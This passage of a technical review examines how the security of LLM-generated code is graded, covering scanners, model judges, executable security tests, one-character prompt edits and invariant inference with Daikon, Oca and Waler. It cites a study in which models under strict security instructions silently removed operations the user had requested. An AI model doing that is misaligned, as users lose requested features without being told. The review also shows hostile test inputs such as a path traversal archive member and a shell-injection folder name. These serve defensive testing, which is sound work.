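The judge flagged 2,545 snippets (68.8%) for at least one violation. Four scanners together flagged 1,266 (34.2%). They caught none of the authorisation bypasses and only 44 of the 651 hard-coded credentials that the judge reported. Flawfinder, which searches C code for dangerous function names, flagged 1,130 of those 1,266 snippets. CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 138 between them. The 148 prompts describe different tasks, so the study provides evidence about graders but doesn't test the effect of rewording a prompt.

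### Whether the grader that flags more finds more

Nobody has established which of the 3,700 snippets are vulnerable, so the published totals don't show whether the gap is a difference in detection, as Peng and colleagues present it, or the result of false alarms by the judge. If the judge was right about every snippet, the scanners found at most half of the vulnerable ones. If the scanners were right, the judge raised a false alarm on at least 53% of the secure ones. The researchers checked 36 of the judge's results by hand in a pilot and reported high accuracy, without giving a figure.

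The paper also doesn't report how many snippets both methods flagged. The totals allow any overlap from 111 to 1,266, so the scanners may have flagged as many as 1,155 snippets that the judge passed. For buffer overflows, Flawfinder, which searches for function names, flagged more files than the judge did (823 against 785), but a higher count doesn't show better detection.

Pourleyli and colleagues tested what a model judge adds to scanners. Their model reported 394 possible weaknesses in programs that had passed both scanners, and an agent then tried to exploit each one. It confirmed 120 and partly confirmed 20, while 208 attacks failed and 46 were inconclusive. A failed attack doesn't prove that the reported weakness was a false alarm, and the same model both reported the weaknesses and wrote the attacks. Even so, the result suggests that a judge's extra flags are a mixture of real flaws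 and mistakes.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) warns that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of vulnerabilities in generated code. The figure appears to be inferred from pass rates, which are doubtful evidence of missed vulnerabilities. CodeQL passed nearly every program, while two other scanners passed about 25 percentage points fewer. The paper's manual check is better evidence and less favourable to CodeQL. Among the 42 programs in the results table, CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable ones. A judge based on Llama 3.3 missed none, but only because it flagged all 42 programs.

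*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a mathematical condition, to prove that flaws exist. CodeQL detected none of 90 proven flaws, and six scanners together detected two. Most of the flaws were integer overflows. For example, a C program may reserve memory for n numbers of four bytes each without checking that 4n fits in 32 bits. If n is too large, the result wraps around to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

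The proofs show that some n causes an overflow, but not that an attacker can choose n. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool selected the 90 flaws, and the sample contains only flaws that this tool can find. The 98% miss rate is therefore strong evidence about how scanners perform on integer overflows but provides little evidence about how they perform on other weaknesses.

### How grading errors affect a pair of programs

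Two further studies compared scanners with independent verdicts. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) had reviewers label 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, some written for LLMSecEval prompts. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks, SecEvalPlus, which has security tests that run the code, and RiskyPy, which has a model judge. For the second study, the table shows results for programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Some of the percentages for secure programs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

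| Study and source of the verdicts | Grader | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, human labels | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, human labels | Semgrep | 54% | 32% |
| Dai and colleagues, human labels | CodeQL | 10% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues, human labels | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 95% | 86% |
| Rahman and colleagues, security tests | Scanners | 15% | 12% |
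| Lunghi and colleagues, security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 2% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, model judge | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 86% |

A useful grader flags many insecure programs and few secure ones. In the last row, the scanners flag almost all the insecure programs, but RiskyPy contains only tasks whose typical solutions trigger a scanner. The scanners also flag most of the secure programs, so a flag is weak evidence that a program is insecure.

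Only 65% of Semgrep's verdicts on Firouzi and Ghafari's programs were correct. Its overall rate was still close, with 40% of programs flagged and 39% vulnerable, because its false alarms happened to offset its misses. These errors don't cancel in a comparison of two programs. To report a real loss, a scanner has to pass the secure baseline program and flag the insecure variant. If its errors on the two programs are independent, Semgrep does this for 0.68 × 0.54, or about 37%, of such pairs. It also reports a loss in 0.68 × 0.32, or about 22%, of pairs in which both programs are secure. For CodeQL, the figures are about 30% and 10%.

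If one pair in ten contained a real loss and both programs were secure in the other nine, about one in six Semgrep flags and about one in four CodeQL flags would be real. Two programs for the same task often share the code that triggers a rule, which would reduce false alarms but also hide some real losses, as with extractall.

Scanner errors also distort comparisons of vulnerability rates. *The Language of Security* counts a program as vulnerable if CodeQL reports at least one weakness. With the error rates that Firouzi and Ghafari measured, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two prompt wordings would appear as about 2 points.

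Model judges may do better with narrower questions. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, two experts judged whether 50 programs were secure overall and agreed on only 66% of them. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one specified weakness in each program and agreed almost perfectly. A developer could ask a model judge whether the variant program still keeps archive members inside the destination folder, rather than whether it is secure.

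A grader can also rank the two programs instead of grading each separately. Rahman and colleagues have a language model review a finished program once for security and once for style, and measure how likely the model is to reproduce each of the program's tokens in each case. If the security review calls for a check before a certain line, the tokens in that line become less likely, so even a missing guard has a measurable effect. Given several programs for one task, this method chose a secure one in 74% of the cases where the choice mattered, compared with 54% for a random choice. The method would also need a threshold to detect a lost property, because one of two programs always ranks lower, even when both are safe.

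### What the text of a program can settle

A hard-coded password or a weak hash function is visible in the code, so a rule can find it without running the program. Scanners still miss such flaws when they lack the right rule. Pourleyli and colleagues scanned 1,355 programs, and neither scanner reported a weak random number generator (CWE-338) in any of them, although the later attacks confirmed all 15 suspected cases. Confirming such a case often only requires showing that the generator isn't designed for cryptography, which is usually clear from its name. A developer can fix this by adding a rule to the scanner. The low count for hard-coded credentials in Peng and colleagues' study may also reflect a disagreement about definitions, such as whether a placeholder password counts.

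Path traversal is harder to judge by reading the code. The attacks confirmed only 7 of 35 suspected cases. Blain and Noiseux also tried a path traversal attack on a program that unpacks archives, and the Python version blocked it although the code contained the vulnerable pattern. A careful reader can see that the variant unpacking function has no guard, but would find it much harder to see that the baseline program's guard fails for a folder called uploads-old.

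Integer overflow depends on the values that reach a calculation, so detecting it reliably takes a solver or running the code with a large enough number. Authorisation depends on who is allowed to do what, which no general rule can specify. A model judge can guess that policy from the code, but someone has to state it before writing a test. The unpacking functions have a simple policy, and running both programs on one hostile archive reveals the missing guard.

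## Executable security tests and one-character prompt edits

A test that runs a program on a hostile input can check whether the attack succeeded, however the programmer wrote the guard. Sternfeld and colleagues used such tests to measure how tiny changes to a prompt affect the security of the generated code, on far more programs than people could grade. The tests come from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 types of weakness.

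### How CWEval judges a program

Each task in *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a function without mentioning security, as an ordinary request would. Functional tests compare the function's results with expected values. Security tests attack the function and check the outcome, which can involve more than the return value. If the weakness lets an attacker keep the computer busy, the test sets a time limit. For some memory errors in C, the test runs the program with a tool that reports access to memory outside the permitted range. For SQL injection, it checks whether the attack changed the data.

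Each task also has at least two reference programs for checking the tests. One passes every test, while another passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. They show that a working solution can be vulnerable, that the tests can detect the flaw, and that it can be fixed without losing any of the requested behaviour.

The functional tests matter because code that does nothing is usually safe. If the unpacking function contains only "return False", it passes the security test because it never writes a file outside the destination folder. It is more useful to know whether the same program passes both kinds of test.

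Scoring security alone can make a failed defence look successful. SafeCoder trains models on examples of secure code. In its original evaluation, which used separate benchmarks for function and security, it made CodeLlama-7B's code much more secure and no less functional. When Peng, Cui and colleagues tested function and security on the same programs, the training lowered the share that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and was secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the secure share barely changed, from 45% to 48%.

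*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with SafeCoder and two other defences. CodeQL passed 65% to 99% of the expected outputs, but only 3% to 13% passed unit tests for both function and security. Between 37% and 60% didn't work at all.

A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) found that stricter security instructions sometimes led models to remove or rewrite an operation the user had explicitly requested, without noting the change. A security test alone would count that as an improvement.

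Running both sets of tests on a variant program also separates losses that a developer would probably notice, because the program no longer works, from hidden ones like the missing guard in the unpacking example.

### Eighteen edits for every token

Sternfeld and colleagues tested three open models that specialise in code: CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion). They used 108 tasks, which matches CWEval without its 11 tasks on memory safety in C. For every token in a prompt, they made six versions of each of three edits:

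- replacing one character with a random letter
- replacing three characters with random letters
- replacing the whole token with one of the ten that the model represents most similarly.

Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so each had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions. Across all tasks and models, this produced about 730,000 programs, each of which went through both sets of tests.

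A prompt edit can only make code lose its security if the original prompt produced secure code. The pass rates for each language imply that the unaltered prompts led to working, secure code on about 23% of the tasks for CodeLlama (about 25 tasks), 28% for DeepSeek-Coder (about 31) and 45% for Qwen3-Coder (about 49). The evidence about lost security therefore comes only from these tasks, despite the very large number of edits.

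### How often the outcome changed

The main analysis counts a task as affected if at least ten edits changed the outcome. By this measure, edits affected a large share of tasks for all three models. Changes in security alone were less common than changes in function. Sternfeld and colleagues report the shares for each model and language rather than as one overall rate.

Ten edits are about half a percent of the altered versions of a prompt, so a task can count as affected even if nearly every typo is harmless. Raising the threshold to 50 edits, or 2% to 3%, leaves fewer tasks with changes in security alone. In Python, edits affected many tasks, but only a small fraction of the edits to each one mattered, so a developer who tries a handful of typos on a Python prompt could easily miss that it is sensitive. In Go, edits affected few tasks but often changed the outcome on those.

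Some tasks were much more fragile. For at least 18 kinds of task in the benchmark, 10% or more of the edits changed whether the code was both working and secure, in at least one model and language. One of these tasks was unpacking a tar archive. In every model and language, fewer than 10% of the edits changed whether the unpacking code worked, so some edits must have added or removed security while the code kept working. The same is true of the tasks on resource exhaustion and signature verification.

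Edits did more harm than good on average, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Part of this pattern may come from how the study calculates the averages, since it averages harmful changes over tasks where the original program passed and beneficial ones over tasks where it failed. If edits left CodeLlama's overall rate of working, secure code at 23%, there would be as many losses as gains. But the losses would be averaged over about 25 tasks and the gains over about 83, so the average loss rate would be more than three times the average gain rate. For Qwen3-Coder, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.2. The averages show that an edit can easily break a working, secure program, but they don't show that typos make a model's code less secure overall.

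### Ruling out chance

The main experiment ran at temperature 0. To check whether the outcomes were stable, Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs from each unaltered prompt. The test results differed among the three in only 2 of 324 cases (108 tasks on each of three models), so a single run departs from the usual result about 0.2% of the time on average, or about four times in 2,000 runs. One changed outcome among 2,000 edits is therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered, but ten changed outcomes are hard to explain by chance unless the task is one of the few with unstable results.

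A second experiment sampled ten completions per prompt at temperature 0.8. It compared each altered prompt with the original using Fisher's exact test, with a correction that limited the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%. With so few completions and so many comparisons, only large shifts could reach significance. Even so, the number of tasks with at least ten significant edits was about the same as the number with at least ten effective edits at temperature 0, which suggests that the wording itself matters.

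The effect also appeared in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, and in a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Edits tended to do more damage with the larger model.

### Where an edit does most harm

The harm from an edit increased through the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle, which usually contains the main description of the task, and declined towards the end. At most positions, only a few of the 18 edits had any effect, so testing one typo in a word gives little evidence about others in the same word.

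The edit that removed the guard from the unpacking function changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", a quarter of the way into the prompt. Another edit, to the description of a C++ function that lists a folder's contents, changed "a user-provided directory path" to "a user-provided directory LotY". Qwen3-Coder's code for the original prompt passed the folder's name to the listing program as a separate argument. Its code for the altered prompt inserted the name into a shell command, so a folder name of "tmp && echo hacked!" would run the attacker's command. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the edit removed a cue that the path was untrusted, but the altered description still contained the words "user-provided".

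Some edits in the study change what the prompt asks for, so they aren't irrelevant in the sense used here. In a task about building web addresses, changes to the worked examples often removed an input check from the generated code. An edit to the expected output can make an example contradict the description, so the two prompts no longer ask for quite the same function. Replacing a whole token can also change the meaning. But the three types of edit had similar effects, so changes of meaning probably don't explain most of the results.

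### Signs of trouble before any code appears

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the test results from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The mean AUC was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as a missing path check, and 0.674 for insecure defaults, such as a weak algorithm.

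One possible reason is that a guard changes the structure of the whole function, so the model has to plan for it early, whereas a safer default may depend on a single token much later. The researchers sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand, so the difference needs confirmation on other tasks. At this accuracy, a probe could help decide which programs to test first but couldn't replace the tests. It also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't provide.

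### Larger changes to the wording

*The Language of Security* tested the removal of phrases from prompts, a bigger change than a typo, and found a modest average effect. The study started with 150 prompts, produced 4,320 variants for each of three languages, and used only CodeQL to grade the generated programs. The share of Python programs that CodeQL flagged rose from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4, from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen 2.5 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene-V2. (The paper's text describes the Python variants as less vulnerable, but its table shows the opposite.) In C, CodeQL flagged at most 1.4% of programs with or without the deletions.

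With 150 original programs per model, each baseline rate has a standard error of about four points, so none of the Python increases is clearly distinguishable from chance. Longer prompts also contribute more variants because they have more phrases to remove. If longer prompts tend to describe riskier tasks, the variants would look more vulnerable even if the deletions had no effect.

The same problem affects the study's most striking result, that deletions late in a Python prompt were the most dangerous. When the missing phrase came from the sixth sentence, CodeQL flagged every program by Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. But only prompts with at least six sentences can lose a phrase there, and the programs generated from the full prompts may have been vulnerable too. Comparing each program with the one generated from its original prompt would show whether the deletion introduced the vulnerability.

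Tessa and colleagues reworded the comments that accompany a coding task to test whether defences still worked. One defence, SVEN, steers the model towards secure code by adding learned numerical values to its input. CodeGen, an older and fairly small model, wrote code that CodeQL judged secure 93.7% of the time with SVEN. The rate for SafeCoder was 89.0%. The table shows how much three of the rewordings lowered these rates.

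| Change to the comments | SVEN (points) | SafeCoder (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the security advice | −13.1 | −8.4 |
| Rewrite as informal questions from a beginner | −9 | −2.7 |
| Keep one comment, as a short question | −2 | −2.6 |

The largest drops come from a relevant change to the prompt, which turns "validate inputs" into "disable input validation". The beginner's questions, which are the closest to a harmless rewording, lowered SVEN's rate by more than the 8.2 points in CrowdStrike's headline comparison. However, these results are based on CodeQL. On the benchmark with unit tests, CodeQL passed 66.3% of SVEN's expected outputs, but only 5.8% were both working and secure, so the drops may be weak evidence about usable code.

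### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) ran CWEval on 32 models, including several from 2026, with 100 programs per task and unchanged prompts. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o. Some of the improvement may come from training data that included the benchmark, which appeared in January 2025.

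Path traversal is still common. For every newest-generation model except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least half of the working programs for these tasks were insecure. The Python programs for unpacking archives called extractall without a filter, as the variant program does.

The study also shows how much security can vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose b of the n programs for a task are both working and secure. The chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one of them is

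1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 10 of 100 programs are working and secure, the chance is 10% for one attempt but 99.9% for 50. In every model family, the gap between working code and code that is also secure was smaller with 50 attempts than with one. On some tasks, then, even the newer models write secure code on some attempts and insecure code on others.

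The closest evidence on how newer models respond to reworded prompts comes from *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026). They asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, to build web applications, giving each request in its original form and in four rewordings. Scanners often found the same weaknesses whatever the wording. This suggests that many flaws come from the model rather than the wording, but it doesn't show how often a model includes a security check under one wording and omits it under another.

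Explicitly asking for secure code helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *SecureForge* (2026), frontier models still wrote vulnerable code more than 13% of the time while passing unit tests, even when the prompt referred to the weakness being tested. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports an average safe rate of 84.3% for six commercial models with a general request for secure code, and 95.4% with task-specific guidance.

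Nobody appears to have published the one-character experiment on a frontier model from 2026. Sternfeld and colleagues say that it would take too much computing, and that closed models don't expose the internal states that the probes require. But testing only the effect of wording doesn't require those states, and it could use a sample of the edits to reduce the computing. If none of 300 random edits to one prompt caused a change at temperature 0, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the possible edits to that prompt would.

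### What the test's author didn't think of

A security test covers only the attacks its writer had in mind. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by dividing the tests for 31 tasks into a visible set and a hidden set, each covering different kinds of behaviour or attack. Of 213 programs that passed every visible test, 12 (5.6%) failed a hidden one. One program for checking web addresses passed the visible tests but failed on addresses with several levels of subdomain, embedded user details or encoded punctuation.

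Those 213 programs came from models that had seen only the task description. When the prompt also included the visible tests, 73 of 389 passing programs (18.8%) failed a hidden test. The lower rate, from the 213 programs, is the better guide for a developer who tests a finished variant program. The 18.8% rate is a reason to keep some tests out of the prompt, because a model can write code that passes the tests it has seen without handling related attacks.

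CWEval's test for unpacking archives has such a gap. It passed DeepSeek-Coder's original program as secure even though the program's commonprefix check was flawed. To catch the flaw, the test's author would have had to think of a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the destination's, such as uploads-old.

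## Inferring invariants from program runs with Daikon and Oca

The author of a security test has to decide what to check, whereas invariant inference derives the conditions from runs of the baseline program.

Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe the best-known tool for doing this. Daikon finds likely invariants in four steps:

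1. It instruments the program, which means adding instructions that record the values of variables each time a function starts or returns.
2. The developer runs the instrumented program on a set of inputs, usually its tests.
3. Daikon fills in a fixed set of templates with the recorded variables. The 2007 version had 75 templates, such as "x is never 0", "x lies between a and b", "x ≤ y" and "the list x is sorted".
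4. It checks each resulting condition against the recorded values, discards any condition that a single run falsifies, and reports the rest.

Daikon's output depends heavily on the test inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a stack with a fixed maximum size, Daikon correctly reports that the index of the top element never exceeds the last position in the stack's array. It also reports that no element of the stack is null, but only because the tests never put a null value there. Ernst and colleagues point out that a reported invariant such as "x > 0" may likewise mean that no test used zero or a negative number.

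Daikon can infer false invariants even when the tests cover every branch of the code. In *Proving or Disproving Likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning*, Denmat, Gotlieb and Ducassé (2005) ran Daikon on a short function that takes two integers, n and r, and returns r + 1 if n is positive and odd, and r otherwise. From 25 tests that covered every branch, Daikon inferred that the result is never less than r, that the result is 0 whenever r is 0, and that r is 0 whenever the result is 0. They used a solver to prove the first condition and disprove the other two. When n = 1, for example, the function returns 1 for r = 0 and 0 for r = −1.

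Daikon partly guards against coincidence by estimating the probability that random inputs would satisfy a condition, and reporting the condition only if that probability is below a threshold. If a variable is equally likely to take any whole value from −5 to 5, the chance that it avoids 0 in 10 runs is (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, so the absence of 0 means little. Over 100 runs, the chance falls below 0.01%. However, the archives that ordinary users upload aren't random in this sense. They almost never contain "../", so thousands of runs can give strong statistical support to a condition that a single hostile archive would break.

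### Conditions written by a language model

Templates can only express relationships that someone anticipated, though users can write new ones for Daikon. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) presents Oca, a tool for Java in which a language model proposes the conditions. One example is a method from the Spring framework that converts a collection to a requested type. If the collection is already of a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Oca found this relationship, while Daikon reported only that the method does not change one of its object's fields.

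For each method entry and exit, Oca sends the model the method's code, the variables available at that point, a description of the surrounding class, and one or two worked examples. It requests up to five conditions, each written as a Boolean Java expression. Oca then discards expressions that use unavailable variables, are tautologies (such as "A or not A"), or contain risky operations such as creating new objects. It also discards any that the Java compiler rejects.

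For each remaining condition, Oca inserts a probe, a short piece of code that evaluates the condition whenever a test reaches that point in the program. Oca then runs the project's tests. If the condition is false or causes an error, Oca records it as falsified and stops checking it. Oca reports every condition that at least one test evaluates and none falsifies. In the experiments, an average of 28% of the reported conditions called one of the project's own methods, which Daikon's templates can't do.

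A condition that calls a method, unlike one that only compares two numbers, may alter the program's data or never finish. Oca relies on the tests to detect altered data. If a test passes normally but fails with the probes in place, Oca repeatedly switches off groups of conditions and reruns the tests until it finds the ones responsible, then disables them. Oca misses any alteration that doesn't make a test fail.

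Evaluating one condition can also run a method that contains another probe, on inputs that the program would never have supplied. Oca therefore skips any probe it reaches while evaluating a condition on the same thread (a single sequence of execution). This also stops two conditions from triggering each other forever. If a run produces no output for too long or exceeds its time limit, Oca ends it and disables the condition it was evaluating. It then starts again with twice as much time, up to a maximum.

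A newly generated function often has no tests, which would leave Oca with little protection against side effects. For the unpacking function, a model might propose the condition that calling unpack again returns the same value. Checking this would extract the archive a second time, and Oca would disable the condition only if a test failed as a result.

### Oca compared with Daikon

Arvan and colleagues compared the two tools on open-source Java projects. Oca used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

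| Comparison | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 50 inspected conditions | 9 (18%) | 38 (76%) |
| Bugs exposed, out of 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Running time on 11 projects | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space on 11 projects | 27 GB | 827 GB |

A false positive is a condition that held in every test but isn't true in general. Two reviewers judged each condition without knowing which tool had produced it, and a third researcher settled their 11 disagreements. If the conditions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10% to 31% for Oca and 63% to 86% for Daikon. The sample came from only 19 methods, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the gap is hard to explain by chance. When the prompt changes, false positives can cause false alarms, because a correct variant program may break a condition that the baseline program satisfied only by accident.

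The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes. For each bug, the researchers ran the faulty version on the tests that do not reveal the bug and collected the conditions that held. They then ran the bug-revealing tests to see which of these conditions failed. A bug counted as exposed if at least one of the failed conditions held throughout the tests of the fixed version.

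Oca's lead on bugs is much less certain than its lead on false positives. Five of its nine bugs came from one project, and on the other four projects Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon three. A sign test on the bugs that only one tool exposed gives a 13% to 18% chance of a gap at least this large between equally good tools. The range reflects uncertainty about one bug that both tools may have exposed.

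Both tools missed most of the bugs even though Arvan and colleagues had given them inputs known to trigger every one. The researchers left out the search for such inputs so that they could compare the conditions alone. They also used the fixed version to rule out false alarms, but a developer doesn't usually have a program known to be correct. A developer would therefore probably find fewer bugs and get more false alarms.

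Two projects account for most of Daikon's totals. The networking library Netty took 1,550 of the 2,817 minutes, and the data platform Hudi took 683 of the 827 GB. Daikon was faster than Oca on four of the 11 projects. But the totals leave out Daikon's worst cases. On three projects, the researchers recorded only a sample of the values because full runs had failed, and they excluded 11 Defects4J projects on which Daikon ran out of time or crashed.

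Running either tool on a single generated function would probably cost little. Oca's model calls cost about $55 and produced 53,993 reported conditions. Each method entry or exit yields at most five conditions, so the average cost per entry or exit was about half a cent or less.

### Finding a faulty line

In *SEMLOC*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how well Daikon's conditions and model-written ones help find the line that contains a bug. They collected 809 Python functions with real bugs and tests that expose them. Daikon inferred its conditions from the passing tests. Four language models wrote theirs after seeing the code, the passing tests, and the failing tests with their error messages. The researchers inserted each set of conditions into the code, ran all the tests, and ranked the lines by how closely violations of the conditions coincided with test failures.

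Daikon produced an average of 78 conditions per program, which ranked the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs. The models wrote an average of 3.4, which ranked it first in 32.2%. Part of this gap comes from the failing tests, which show the models what went wrong. A developer checking a variant program for a hidden loss of security has no failing test to give a model, so the models' advantage would probably be smaller.

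An alarm also matters more to that developer than a line number, and Daikon did better as an alarm. In 358 of the 809 programs (44%), at least one failing test violated a condition that Daikon had inferred.

The models' conditions were often wrong. Of those that failing tests violated, 52% also didn't hold in the corrected program. Passing tests violated 34% of all the models' conditions. Oca's procedure would have removed some of the wrong conditions, because it discards any that a passing test violates.

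The study provides little evidence about missing guards. Yang and colleagues kept only bugs, such as a wrong operator or an incomplete condition, where the faulty and corrected functions contain the same kinds of statements. Deleting the loop that checks archive members removes whole statements, so the dataset contains no bug like the one in the variant unpacking program.

### Invariants of the unpacking function

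Daikon and Oca weren't designed for Python, although Yang and colleagues wrote an adapter that lets Daikon use data from Python programs. The procedure is easy to follow by hand for the two unpacking functions. Suppose a developer uses Python 3.13 to run the baseline program on ordinary archives, and the destination folder /srv/app/uploads already exists.

When the function returns, a tool can record its two arguments, archive and dest, and its result. It might infer that dest is always "/srv/app/uploads" and that the result is always True. Neither condition concerns where the files end up. When the variant program extracts a member named "../config.py", it also returns True, so its arguments and result look the same as those of a safe extraction. The important difference is in the file system, which Daikon doesn't record by default. A small wrapper can make it visible:

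```python
def observe(unpack, archive, dest):
    before = snapshot("/srv/app")
    result = unpack(archive, dest)
    written = changed_files(before, snapshot("/srv/app"))
    return result, written
```

Here snapshot and changed_files are placeholders for two functions. The first records the path and contents of every file under /srv/app, and the second lists the paths that are new or different afterwards. This wrapper would miss files that an archive places elsewhere through absolute paths, so a real test should run in an isolated system and record every file on it.

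If the tool also has the archive's list of files, it can find three relevant conditions that hold in the baseline program's ordinary runs: the function returns True, it writes one file for each file in the archive, and every file it writes lies in the destination folder. The variant program also satisfies all three on ordinary archives, so the tool flags nothing, however many of these archives the developer tries. The next table shows what happens when the archive contains a single file named "../config.py".

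| Condition inferred from ordinary archives | Baseline program | Variant program |
|---|---|---|
| The function returns True | Violated | Satisfied |
| It writes one file for each file in the archive | Violated | Satisfied |
| Every file it writes lies in the destination folder | Satisfied | Violated |

The secure program violates more conditions than the insecure one because it had never refused an archive before. A developer who only counted violations would suspect the wrong program. Running the hostile archive on the baseline program during inference prevents this mistake. The tool then discards the conditions about returning True and writing every file, but keeps the one about the destination folder, which the variant program violates.

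Daikon would probably need an extra template to express that a path lies inside a folder. A language model could write this condition directly. It could also read the guard in the baseline program and propose "if any member leads outside the destination, the function returns False". Ordinary archives have no such member, so they satisfy this condition trivially, and a tool like Oca would report it although no run had tested it. The model would have recovered the security property without an example of an attack. But the variant program also satisfies the condition on ordinary archives, for the same reason.

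Invariants therefore give the developer properties to check, but not the inputs that would reveal a violation. The developer still needs an archive with "../" in a member's name, which a generator like those used in property-based testing could produce.

A condition also has to refer to something that both programs contain. In the original pair that Sternfeld and colleagues published, the baseline program checks paths in a helper function, is_within, which the variant lacks, so a tool can't check conditions about is_within on the variant. A secure variant could also lack the helper and do the same check inside its main loop or use the filter built into Python's tarfile module, so the helper's absence isn't enough to show that a program is insecure. Conditions about the arguments, results and effects of the requested function carry over more reliably.

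### Missing checks in web applications

*Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, 2010) presents Waler, a system that uses Daikon to look for missing security checks in Java web applications. Scripts first use an application as its developers intended, for example by logging in, buying items and visiting administration pages. From these runs, Daikon infers conditions such as "the user is an administrator whenever this page changes a setting". A second tool then searches for ways to violate these conditions.

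Waler then runs a model checker, a program that systematically explores the possible paths through code. It treats the user's input as unknown and tries different sequences of page requests, including ones the application's links don't offer. This lets it find violations that normal use would never produce.

Many of Daikon's conditions reflected only the scripts. On one settings page, for instance, it inferred that the user's name was always "admin@jspcart.com", the account the scripts used. Waler's main filter keeps a condition only if some path through the application contains a check that enforces it. If another path to the same point can violate the condition, Waler reports a possible flaw. It also keeps conditions that equate data about the logged-in user with data in a database query, even if no check enforces them, because such matches are rarely coincidental.

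Felmetsger and colleagues tested Waler on four real applications and eight written by students. Daikon inferred about 177,000 conditions, and Waler reported violations of 113. They grouped these into 67 alerts, of which 48 were vulnerabilities, 11 were other bugs and 8 were false alarms. (The paper's table lists 30 vulnerabilities in the real applications and 18 in the students', but its text gives 29 for the real applications.) In an online shop called JspCart, 4 of the 45 administration pages checked that the user had logged in but not that the user was an administrator, so any customer could change settings such as the processing charge on purchases.

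The JspCart result resembles the loss of a check between two generated programs, with the correctly protected pages as the baseline. A developer could adapt Waler's filter to keep only conditions that a check in the baseline program enforces, then search for inputs that make the variant program violate them. For the unpacking function, the filter would keep the condition about the destination folder and discard the one about always returning True. Nobody appears to have tried this approach on programs generated from different prompts.

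Waler also could not observe data outside the program's variables on its own. For each database query, the researchers added an empty function and passed it the relevant data, so that Daikon would record the values. The wrapper around the unpacking function does the same for files. Waler took 76 hours to analyze JspCart on a desktop computer of the period, but no more than about 90 seconds for any of the student applications. The time for a generated function would probably be closer to that of the small applications, although file operations are harder to explore with unknown inputs.

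### Learning from an insecure baseline program

Inference treats the baseline program's behavior as normal. One of Waler's test applications, a message board called JaCoB, asked users for a password and then ignored it. It also showed every user's private information to the public. Daikon inferred 81,832 conditions from JaCoB, and Waler reported no violations, because the application behaved in the same insecure way throughout.

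A flaw in the baseline program can even hide a worse one in the variant program. Suppose the developer makes the inference runs more thorough by including an archive with a member named "../uploads-old/a.txt". The baseline program's faulty guard lets this file through, which falsifies the condition that every written file lies in the destination folder. The tool discards the condition, so it no longer raises an alarm when the variant program overwrites config.py.

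The weaker condition that every written path begins with the characters "/srv/app/uploads" would still hold. It catches the overwritten config.py but accepts files in uploads-old. If the developer reuses it on later programs, it will miss the same flaw there.

Insecure baselines may be common. For the three main models that Sternfeld and colleagues tested, the original prompts produced working, secure code on fewer than half of the tasks. A developer who infers conditions from a single generated program should therefore check its security first, or generate several programs and choose one that passes security tests.

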